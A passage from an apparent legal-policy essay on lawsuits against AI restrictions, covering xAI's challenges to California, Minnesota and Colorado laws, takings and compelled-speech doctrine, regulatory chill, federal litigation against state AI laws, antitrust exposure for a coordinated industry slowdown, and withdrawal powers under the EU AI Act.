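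xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. The company says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. California answers that xAI still has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the judges may have to choose a test for the speech claim along the way. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief for a relaxed test on laws that make companies give accurate information about their products. If xAI's much stricter approach prevailed, Sokhansanj warns, it would threaten long-standing disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law as well as the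 newer ones for AI.

### When publishing a secret is a taking

The takings claim rests on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit safety data. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million producing such data, sued because the agency could use the data when considering competitors' applications and could release some of it to the public.

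The Supreme Court held that the data was property to the extent that it was a trade secret under the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters. Whether using or publishing the data could be a taking depended on when the company had submitted it. From October 1972 to September 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or publishing data from those years could be a taking. The justices said that Monsanto's reliance on this guarantee was a strong enough factor to settle the question by itself. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because a new statute specified in advance what the agency could do with it. The years before 1972 are more relevant to AI. The law then barely addressed confidentiality, and the Court held that in a heavily regulated industry this silence did not guarantee that the agency would keep data confidential.

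Massachusetts tested the limits of this ruling with a 1996 law on tobacco. Cigarette makers had to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in descending order of weight, leaving out tobacco and a few others. Officials could publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The companies already gave federal officials a combined list that did not identify brands.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down the requirement by two votes to one, with the two judges in the majority giving different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it, so the law was an automatic taking, like a ban on all use of a beachfront lot. The other thought that the automatic rule covers only land, but found that the law failed the three-factor Penn Central test. The law was struck down even though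 it barred officials from publishing anything if the state's attorney general advised that doing so would be an unconstitutional taking.

The outcomes differ mainly because of what the companies received in return. Monsanto got a registration that let it sell a dangerous product, on terms it knew. Massachusetts offered the cigarette makers only permission to go on selling cigarettes. In the 2015 raisin case, the Supreme Court explained *Monsanto* in much the same way, as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards, and refused to extend that reasoning to ordinary produce.

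For AI, much therefore depends on whether judges see a model as more like a pesticide or a raisin. A report on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is very close to hazard information, much closer than a summary of training data published so that consumers can compare chatbots.

### How detailed a safety disclosure could be

Safety tests raise the trade-secret problem only when a law covers information that rivals do not already have. The table shows roughly when this happens.

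| What the developer must publish | Likely to be a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers it tests for and its general procedure | No | Leading developers already publish this |
| Each model's results | Rarely | A score does not show a rival how to build anything |
| Test questions, and the methods used to bring out a model's strongest performance | Often | They are expensive to develop, and the methods can also help to improve a model |
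| The training data and settings of its safeguards | Almost always | Rivals could copy them, and attackers could get around them |

The objection in *Philip Morris* probably begins to apply at the third row. The tobacco companies won even though they only had to disclose a ranked list of ingredients, without exact quantities, so a developer would not need to show that the state wanted every detail of its methods. A law that required developers to describe their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests could be open to the same objection.

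A law requiring developers to publish their test questions would also partly defeat its own purpose, because published questions end up in the data used to train later models, which may then answer from memory. A regulator who needs the details therefore has good reason to ask for them in confidence. Doing so also mostly removes the takings problem, because the information remains a trade secret if only the regulator sees it. The Supreme Court did not object to officials reading Monsanto's data to judge Monsanto's own pesticides. Independent researchers would lose out, because they would need access under a confidentiality agreement to check a developer's results.

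### Musser's warning

Musser argues that a clash between transparency rules and the Takings Clause is increasingly likely because AI companies depend heavily on secrecy. Copyright probably does not protect model weights, since no human wrote them, and many improvements are too abstract or too diffuse to patent. That leaves companies with trade secret protection, which ends when the information is published. Even small disclosures are unusually risky in AI. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, requires only the other model's answers, and attackers who know how a developer collects data can plant material that makes the next model misbehave.

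Politicians, meanwhile, keep turning to disclosure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that a program used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Computer scientists then proved that no such program can satisfy several intuitive definitions of fairness at once when the underlying rates of reoffending differ. Lawmakers who could not agree on a standard of fairness proposed instead that companies disclose how their systems work. Musser makes four proposals:

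1. Lawmakers should stop treating transparency as the default answer. They can set numerical performance standards or rely on existing liability law, neither of which requires a company to reveal its methods.
2. Where disclosure is worthwhile, the law should avoid promising secrecy for what companies submit. This follows *Monsanto*, although some scholars think that a state cannot make a company give up its property as the price of a licence.
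3. The law should include a way to claim compensation. Monsanto had to take its dispute over the value of its data to arbitration first, and that helped the pesticide law survive.
4. Regulators should be ready to go to court and argue that emergencies or public health excuse them from paying.

There are several arguments against the warning. Musser concedes that most current proposals would require only information too general to be secret, and courts have struck down only one whole statute on this ground. Hattingh thinks a company could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing how. He also doubts that developers who invested while AI regulation was still taking shape could reasonably expect none to follow. That argument is weaker for AB 2013 than for later laws, because a company that released a model in 2023 cannot now decide to stay out of California. But it gets stronger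 with each new disclosure law, because companies that develop secrets after a law passes have notice that they may have to disclose them.

Ninth Circuit precedent also tends to favor the states. In the 2025 ruling that Bernal followed on speech, the court rejected drug makers' takings claim over prices they had to report to Oregon. In 2019, the Supreme Court said that state measures, like federal ones, should normally stay in force if the owner can sue for compensation. Nearly every state allows such suits, so federal judges now have less reason to copy the remedy in *Philip Morris*.

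Lawmakers can also avoid most of the danger with one clause that lets developers redact trade secrets, although the company then makes the first decision about what the public may not see. Musser's warning therefore looks overstated for now as a description of what courts are likely to do to state AI laws, and the speech claim is the larger threat. The warning is more useful as advice to anyone drafting a law that would make developers publish their methods in detail.

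### Other challenges to state AI laws

Courts have decided most of the other cases on free speech grounds. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The plaintiffs included Musk's social network X and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The judge found that one law, which banned people from spreading such material, violated the First Amendment. The other, which required large platforms to block or label it, conflicted with a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

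Two months later New York defeated a challenge to a milder rule, which requires shops to say beside a price if an algorithm set it for that customer using their personal data. A retail trade group called this compelled speech. Because the notice was factual, the judge applied a lenient test from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising and dismissed the suit. New York had held off enforcing the rule during the case, and the rule took effect that November.

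An appeals court has paused Minnesota's law on "nudification" tools while xAI appeals. The law bars companies from letting users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not, with penalties of up to $500,000. The state senate passed it unanimously and only one house member voted against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

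xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it was so broad that it banned protected speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the trial judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech.

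On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, blocked enforcement of the state's AI "nudification" ban during the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. In 2025 the same court ruled against a state legislator because she had waited 16 months to challenge Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, so it did not regard xAI's shorter delay as disqualifying. Without an opinion, the legislature cannot tell whether it needs to narrow the nudification law or abandon it. Minnesota says it will keep defending the law.

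Colorado is the only state that backed down. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025, before anyone had sued, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

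xAI then challenged the Act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in mid-July that Colorado had already repealed the Act.

| State law | Challenger | In court | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: training-data summaries | xAI | Injunction refused; appeal argued | Defended the law, which is in force |
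| California: two laws on election deepfakes | Kohls, X and others | Struck down | Defended both laws and lost |
| New York: notice of algorithmic pricing | Retailers | Dismissed | Defended the law, which took effect |
| Minnesota: nudification tools | xAI | Injunction refused, then granted on appeal | Defending the law |
| Colorado: discrimination by AI | xAI and the Justice Department | Justice Department intervened | Postponed the law before the suit, repealed it afterwards |

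The repeal came soon after the suit, which probably helped the Act's opponents, since a state facing both a rich company and the federal government has reason to reconsider. But those opponents were already winning, and the postponement shows that the Act was in difficulty at least eight months earlier. Businesses had complained about the cost of complying, and the governor had never liked the Act.

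### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Justice Department intervened in the Colorado case after President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. The order called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. It also said that Colorado's Act might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. Trump gave several agencies until 11 March 2026 to work on overriding state laws, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department had met the deadline.

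On 9 January, a Justice Department memo set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* adds that the task force was to consult David Sacks, then at the White House, about which laws to challenge.

The memo lists two main grounds for such suits, that a state law interferes with commerce between the states or that it conflicts with federal law. The first is hard to use because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The second can succeed where Congress has legislated, as the election-deepfake case shows, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a statute overriding state AI rules.

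In Colorado the department argued instead that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it exempted AI tools that increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. LexisNexis (2026) called this the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law since the executive order. The task force may not have been behind the challenge. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The equal-protection argument would not apply to most AI safety laws, which contain no such exemption.

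In August the department again backed xAI, this time in its challenge to Minnesota's law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In both cases the department entered court after a company had sued. It may affect the states mainly by supporting such suits, because a company that sues now has some prospect of federal help, and a state that settles with the company may still face the federal government.

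### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best-known retreat by a state on AI safety came before these events, when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, had passed the legislature in August and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

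Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new leading model. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and cannot punish employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to build an off switch, and it creates no new liability for catastrophes.

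The public record offers little evidence that the threat of lawsuits scared the state away from strong rules. Newsom's veto message did not mention the risk of a lawsuit. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He also stressed how many leading AI companies are in California. Industry had lobbied hard against the bill, but its main worry was that developers, not the state, would be sued. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended starting with transparency. Musser likewise attributes the shift to lawmakers' uncertainty about what substantive rules to write.

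The trade secret provisions in SB 53 do look like a precaution against lawsuits. They let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and require the state to leave them out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls the provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims. But they cannot have been a response to xAI's suit, which came three months after Newsom signed the bill. Wiener seems to have carried the idea over from SB 1047, which also let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans. And Newsom signed AB 2013, which has no such protection, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. He would hardly have done that if the state had been worried about paying for trade secrets. Officials may have had concerns they never recorded, but the written record points to industry pressure and doubts about the policy.

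Transparency laws would be an odd choice for lawmakers trying to avoid lawsuits, because rules about what a company says are harder to defend in court than rules about what it does. If a law required developers to install an off switch, judges would probably ask only whether the requirement was reasonable, at least for models that developers keep on their own servers. xAI's appeal may decide how much harder it is to defend a duty to publish.

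## Whether legal exposure deters or distorts restrictions on AI

Fear of lawsuits seems to have had little influence on California's AI laws, but one state is weak evidence for a general answer. The table compares the main cases. It measures the time from the restriction to the main ruling, except for encryption, where the controls were decades old and the time is measured from Daniel Bernstein's suit.

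| Restriction | Claim | Result | Money paid | Time to ruling | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, 1990s | Free speech | Struck down, but the appeal opinion was withdrawn | None | 22 months | Loosened the rules |
| US gold mines closed, 1942 | Taking | Owners lost | None | Over 15 years | Had already lifted the order |
| Barnwell licensing halted, 1977 | Taking | Company lost | None | 10 years | Had already lifted the ban |
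| German reactors closed, 2011 | Property rights, treaty | Law partly unconstitutional | €2.4 billion | 5 years | Kept the closing dates and settled |
| Kadi's assets frozen by the EU, 2001 | Procedure, property | Freeze annulled | None | 7 years | Listed him again |
| Tornado Cash blacklisted, 2022 | No authority | Users won | None | 27 months | Removed the listing |
| US emergency tariffs, 2025 | No authority | Importers won | About $100 billion refunded by August 2026 | About a year | Imposed tariffs under another statute |
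| Huawei equipment removed in Denmark, 2023 | No authority, expropriation | Order lawful, but the state must pay | 80 million kroner awarded | About 3 years | Appealed |
| TikTok sale law, 2024 | Free speech, taking | TikTok lost | None | 9 months | Held off enforcement for a year |
| US eviction ban, 2020 | No authority, taking | Ban blocked; claim for money goes on | None yet | 11 months; 4 years for the money claim | Contested payment |
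| Ligado's radio network blocked, 2021 | Taking | Undecided | None yet | 5 years to the first appeal ruling | Asked the court to dismiss |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Retaliation, procedure, no authority | Two courts disagreed | None | 3 weeks to the first injunction | Kept the part that survived |
| Order against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No authority (a customer's suit) | Suit withdrawn | None | No ruling in 18 days | Lifted the order after talks |
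| California's training-data law, 2026 | Compelled speech, taking | Injunction refused; appeal pending | None | 2 months | Defended the law |

Only two of these disputes led to large payments. Germany had made specific promises to its power companies, and the tariff refunds returned money that the US Treasury had collected. The Danish award is much smaller and is still under appeal.

The time column matters more for AI because a leading model may stay ahead of its rivals for only about six months, and few of these plaintiffs got any ruling that quickly. Restrictions also did not always end when the government lost. The EU froze Kadi's assets again within three months, and Washington replaced its tariffs within hours.

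However, these are all restrictions that governments imposed. If the fear of lawsuits stops restrictions, it mostly does so before they are issued, so no court case results.

### Rules that governments delay or drop

Researchers call this regulatory chill, meaning that officials weaken, delay or abandon a rule because they fear a suit. Most of the research concerns investment treaties and public health. Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill*, distinguish three kinds:

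- *Anticipatory chill* comes before a rule exists. Officials think about possible claims while making policy, and this slows regulation across a whole field.
- *Response chill* follows a threat. Officials hold back a particular rule because a company might sue, or is already suing another country over a similar one.
- *Precedential chill* follows the end of a dispute. Officials change or drop a rule because of how a similar case turned out.

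The researchers looked for all three kinds of chill in South Africa. Between April 2019 and February 2020 they interviewed 36 officials, academics, campaigners and company representatives about food and alcohol rules. Trade agreements, which only other governments can enforce, inhibited officials more than investment treaties did. The interviewees described one case of response chill, in which South Africa delayed plain packaging for cigarettes for about two years to see how suits against Australia ended. They knew of no precedential chill over food or alcohol. The researchers struggled to recruit people in political posts, so they may have missed the people most likely to drop a rule quietly.

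Plain packaging of cigarettes is the best-documented example because tobacco companies fought it so hard. Australia banned logos and brand colours from packs in 2012. According to *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century*, the High Court dismissed the companies' constitutional challenge that August, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's treaty claim in December 2015, and the World Trade Organization ruled for Australia in June 2020. New Zealand's government announced the same policy in early 2013 but, according to *Protecting noncommunicable disease prevention policy in trade and investment agreements*, delayed its law while it waited on the Australian disputes. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after the treaty claim failed.

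The delay probably set New Zealand back a couple of years, allowing for the time any bill takes, but it did adopt the rule, and it did so without waiting for the trade ruling. Ireland and Britain passed similar laws in March 2015, while Philip Morris was still suing Australia. A government that wants a rule enough can evidently go ahead despite a pending claim. Australia won its case, and so did Uruguay, which Philip Morris had sued over the country's health warnings, but *Addressing NCDs* points out that the litigation cost them millions of dollars and took years.

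There is little wider research. A companion review by much of the same team, *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions* (2021), found very few empirical studies among its 89 sources, and their findings differ. Milsom and colleagues cite 2014 work by Côté, who interviewed Canadian health, safety and environmental regulators and tobacco regulators from other countries and found little regulatory chill. They also cite a 2016 study of officials in Ontario, by Van Harten and Scott, which found that the province had begun vetting proposed rules for the risk of a claim. Both findings could be right, because a ministry can routinely check for legal risk without giving up many rules.

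Potential claims are larger in climate policy. Tienhaara and colleagues (2022), in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition*, estimated what governments might owe foreign investors for cancelling oil and gas projects. They found that treaties protected about a fifth of 55,206 projects, and valued the protected ones by their expected future profits. Governments could owe up to $234 billion for stopping projects that had not yet received final approval and up to another $106 billion for cancelling projects already under development, for a total of up to $340 billion. Boston University's *How Treaty-protected Fossil Fuel Projects Could Delay Climate Action* compares this total with the $321 billion that governments worldwide spent on climate finance in 2020.

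The $340 billion is an upper limit, since it assumes that every protected investor sues and wins its full expected profit. But past awards are substantial. E3G, a climate think tank, counts at least 249 treaty cases over fossil fuels by the end of 2024 and more than $77 billion in compensation by 2023, some of it unrelated to climate rules.

Politicians have occasionally admitted to this fear. New Zealand banned new offshore oil exploration in 2018 but left existing permits alone, and its climate minister later said that a tougher plan "would have run afoul of investor-state settlements". Tienhaara and her co-authors quote this in The Conversation and add that France softened a draft law on ending oil and gas extraction after the Canadian company Vermilion threatened a claim. A government that has faced many claims may have its own reasons to talk up the danger. About 50 renewable-energy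 investors have sued Spain over subsidy cuts, and Spain argues that treaty claims discourage states from acting on climate, according to Tienhaara et al. (2026).

In New Zealand, the fear seems to have limited the restriction to future projects without stopping it. Sparing existing oil permits gives up much of the benefit, because a permit can last for decades. The same compromise would weaken AI restrictions much less. If a government restricted only new AI models, the ones already on the market would be outdated within a year or so. The main exception would be downloadable models, which people can keep modifying.

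### Courts and American rulemaking

Treaty claims are mostly a problem for governments outside the United States. The American version of the chill theory concerns judicial review. Agencies expect a court to demand reasons and evidence for every part of a rule, so they take years to write one or do not try, a result scholars call ossification.

The classic study is Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Congress created a federal car-safety agency in 1966 to set standards for new cars. After courts sent some of its standards back, most famously one on airbags and automatic seat belts in 1972, the agency wrote few major new ones and turned to recalls. Courts readily upheld recalls because the agency only had to show that a particular car had a defect. Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls saved many lives. They argued that judges had steered the agency from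 preventing accidents in general to correcting individual mistakes after cars were sold.

Later work with larger samples weakens the theory. Jason and Susan Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined rules the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 and found only weak and mixed signs that procedure had slowed them. Richard Pierce replied that counting rules hides the problem, because most are routine and only the important, contested ones get stuck. The objection is fair, since any rule that seriously restricted AI would be contested.

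Other research examines what agencies do after they lose in court. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) followed up cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that challengers won major changes in about 40 percent of them. William Jordan (2000) looked at rules that the D.C. Circuit had rejected as inadequately reasoned and found that most agencies eventually achieved what they had wanted. A defeat in court therefore seems to delay agencies more than it stops them, which fits the table above. But all of this research concerns rules that agencies spent months or years preparing, so it provides little evidence about orders that an official signs in an afternoon.

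The European Commission's merger bans are closer to an AI regulator's work, because they are decisions against named companies made under time pressure. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules on leading AI models. It blocked five mergers in 2001. In 2002 the EU's lower court annulled three of its bans, including its ban on the Airtours merger. The Commission then hired a chief economist, tightened its internal checks and blocked only one merger between 2002 and 2006. Companies also proposed over a third fewer mergers in 2003 than in 2001, so the court defeats cannot account for all of the drop. Still, the Commission seems to have grown more cautious after those defeats, even though it had not yet paid damages for any of them.

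### What an 18-day halt might cost the state

A rough calculation, using only invented figures, shows when compensation might deter an official. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million in profit a day, and a government halts it for 18 days. The developer loses $900 million. If it has a 5 percent chance of winning all of that in court, the expected cost to the state is $45 million. The next table varies the length of the halt and the developer's chance of winning.

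| Length of halt | Lost profit | Expected cost at 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $900 million | $9 million | $45 million | $180 million |
| 120 days | $6 billion | $60 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| One year | $18.25 billion | $182.5 million | $912.5 million | $3.65 billion |

The odds of an award would change as the halt got longer. American courts rarely award anything for a short pause but may scrutinize one that lasts more than a year more closely. As the halt lengthens, a realistic estimate might therefore move from the top of the table's 1 percent column to the bottom of its 20 percent column. Between those two cells, the halt becomes 20 times as long and the expected cost grows about 400 times, from $9 million to $3.65 billion.

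Whether that deters anyone depends on the danger. Suppose the halt is meant to prevent a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. With a 5 percent chance of an award, an official who cared only about the Treasury should order the 18-day halt if it makes the attack at least 0.45 percentage points less likely. With a 20 percent chance of an award, the year-long halt would have to make the attack at least 36.5 points less likely. The prospect of an award hardly matters for a short emergency order, but it could matter a great deal for a long one based on weak evidence.

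An official who looks only at the expected award also underestimates the cost of a halt. The developer loses $900 million whether or not anyone repays it, and its customers also lose, although competitors gain some of the business. An official who counted the full $900 million would want the 18-day halt to reduce the risk by nine percentage points. One argument for compensation is that it forces the state to consider this loss.

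Daryl Levinson, a constitutional lawyer, disputed that argument in *Making Government Pay* (2000). He argued that companies respond to costs because they want profits, but governments respond to votes and political pressure. A payment affects an official only if it causes political trouble, and taxpayers hardly notice a cost spread across all of them. Compensation may even make restrictions easier to impose, because it quiets the owners who would have lobbied hardest against them. The American programme to replace Huawei equipment may be an example, since rural carriers had little reason to fight the removal order once Congress had promised them money.

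American budget rules support Levinson's argument. Agencies generally have to repay the Treasury's standing fund for breach-of-contract awards, but not for takings awards. A Commerce Secretary who halted a model would probably have left office before the Treasury paid anything.

The argument is weaker for a small country or an American state, where one award could upset the budget and voters might notice. It also applies only to money. A preliminary injunction can embarrass officials within weeks, and a lawsuit can force them to publish their internal memos, as happened to the Pentagon when Anthropic sued. Judicial review therefore probably deters federal officials more than compensation does.

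### Letters, requests and purchasing rules

Officials who worry about judges do not have to give up a restriction. They can choose a form of it that is harder to challenge, as the car-safety agency did when it turned from standards to recalls. American officials have used several such forms on AI companies since early 2026:

- *A private letter under export law*, which a company can hardly challenge under the ordinary review statute.
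- *A request to delay a release*, which gives a court nothing to cancel.
- *A purchasing decision*, where courts give the government more freedom than when it regulates.
- *A rule aimed at foreigners*, who have weaker constitutional protection, and whose American suppliers have no vested right to sell to them.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models combined the first and the last of these. Commerce's power was over exports, and this distorted the order, which named foreign nationals although an American could misuse the models just as easily.

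It is much harder to show that fear of lawsuits caused it. No public record explains why Commerce chose this tool, but the simplest explanation is that Congress had not given it a better one. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that a compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute "would be immediately frustrated by the courts", and that the June executive order relied on voluntary steps instead. On this view, officials were avoiding certain defeat over their authority, and the cost of compensation was not a factor. Politics also played a part. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy and then intervened company by company, without clear rules. The administration could have asked Congress for a licensing law, but it had promised not to create one.

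The result is nevertheless hard to challenge. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that nobody outside the process knows which models the voluntary framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner's longer account for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes how OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 ended, with Axios reporting on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The process had an applicant, a waiting period and an approval, but no formal refusal that anyone could appeal.

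The framework's secrecy has led to another kind of lawsuit. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). If the group wins, the public may get the documents, but winning would not release a model or limit the government's power to hold one back.

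These indirect methods also protect the public less than an ordinary rule would. A purchasing decision affects only companies that want to sell to the government, and a request works only on companies that fear the consequences of refusing. A developer with no government contracts and little to lose abroad, or one that has already published its weights, could ignore both.

### When laboratories agree to slow down

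Companies that voluntarily restrain AI development also risk being sued. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for the sake of safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in the federal court for Northern California. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they argue that an agreement to improve more slowly reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes the complaint's central phrase in its title.

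The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. To win, they will have to prove that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough, and publicly supporting a proposal is not the same as promising to carry it out. The plaintiffs will also have to show that they lost something, which will be difficult unless a company did slow down.

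If they do prove an agreement, safety would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided it was good. AI companies could answer that they want common testing standards, which courts judge more leniently than a deal on price or output. But a plain agreement to develop more slowly looks like a deal on output.

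Government encouragement would not necessarily protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, although they said federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. Only Congress could have exempted them. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

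Antitrust law therefore pushes against the other distortions. A developer that waits at a government's quiet request risks little under antitrust law, but if the government asks four developers to slow down together and they discuss how, each risks a suit for three times the customers' losses. A binding rule avoids this risk because the companies are obeying a law rather than making a deal. Developers that want a common pause thus have a legal reason to prefer regulation to voluntary promises.

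### Claims under the EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the US federal government, has a statute that expressly provides for taking an AI model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses a request to withdraw its model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the measure is called a request, it changes the provider's legal position because refusal can lead to a fine, so the General Court would probably let the provider challenge it.

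The Commission would have a fairly strong defence. In 2002 the same court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although its manufacturer, Pfizer, objected that nobody had proved it harmed people. The judges held that institutions need not wait for proof, but must have a thorough scientific assessment of the risk. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model before it acts, and a careful evaluation would provide that assessment. A ban based on one company's report of a weakness, produced over a weekend, probably would not meet that standard.

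A provider is unlikely to receive compensation for a lawful restriction. The EU's highest court held in 2008 that EU law, as it then stood, provided no compensation for losses from lawful legislation, and a lawful decision to withdraw a dangerous model would be a weak basis for a claim. If the restriction is unlawful, the provider still has to prove a sufficiently serious breach, which almost every company in the sanctions cases failed to do.

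The Commission's main financial risk comes from fines, because judges can cancel or reduce them, and it must then return the money with interest. After Intel overturned a €1.06 billion antitrust fine in 2022, it claimed a further €593 million in interest. As with the American tariffs, the large payments come when a government has to return money it has collected. This gives the Commission a slight reason to prefer a quick withdrawal order over a large fine.

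The Commission can also avoid litigation by opening a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. It can then accept the provider's commitments, make them binding and close the matter. A provider has little ground to sue over commitments it offered itself. The process resembles the talks that ended Anthropic's shutdown, except that a formal decision records what the company promised.

National governments, which police most products that contain AI, face greater legal exposure. If a Danish authority ordered one company to remove such a product, the company could invoke the constitutional clause under which TDC NET won its award. A Chinese developer might also have a treaty claim against Denmark or Sweden, but not against the EU. A small member state worried about compensation would have good reason to leave a difficult case to the EU where the Act allows it.

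### Lawsuits as a check on safety powers

Some restrictions deserve to fail, but the research on chill leaves them out because it counts only bona fide rules. The EU froze the assets of an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, without any evidence. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's stated reasons for blacklisting Anthropic were a pretext. Fear of a lawsuit would have done good if it had stopped either measure.

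AI gives officials unusual opportunities for abuse. Conner imagines an administration that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and withholds it from the other, or that approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested and delays a competitor's. He concedes that the order against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also complained in June that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to know whether safety was the motive.

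The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about the pressure officials can put on AI companies before issuing any order. If a company cannot earn revenue until the White House approves its model, officials can demand concessions in return, first on safety and later perhaps on what the model can say. Courts are badly placed to stop this, because a company that gets its approval has no wish to sue.

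Lawsuits can also improve restrictions. An agency that expects to defend its restrictions in court has a reason to collect evidence and employ people who understand it. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said of the June measures that officials had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, which left an "almost vibes-based system". After Kadi won, the EU began telling people why it had put them on its sanctions list, and it continued to list many people.

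This benefit comes almost entirely from judicial review. The public learns little about whether an order was honest from a damages award made years later, and Levinson's argument suggests that the officials responsible would not feel the award. Judicial review is also weakest where abuse is easiest, because private letters and informal requests escape most of it, while a published rule with a long record is subject to all of it. A government that acts openly and in good faith therefore carries more legal risk than one that makes threats in private.

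### Designing restrictions that hold up in court

A clear statute would correct much of that imbalance. The tariffs, the eviction ban and the Tornado Cash listing all failed for lack of authority, and Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would also need a new act of Congress. They describe several regulatory systems to copy. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design before anyone can sell it, the Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses construction and operation separately. Their main worry about licensing AI this way is that ordinary rulemaking takes far longer than developing a new generation of models.

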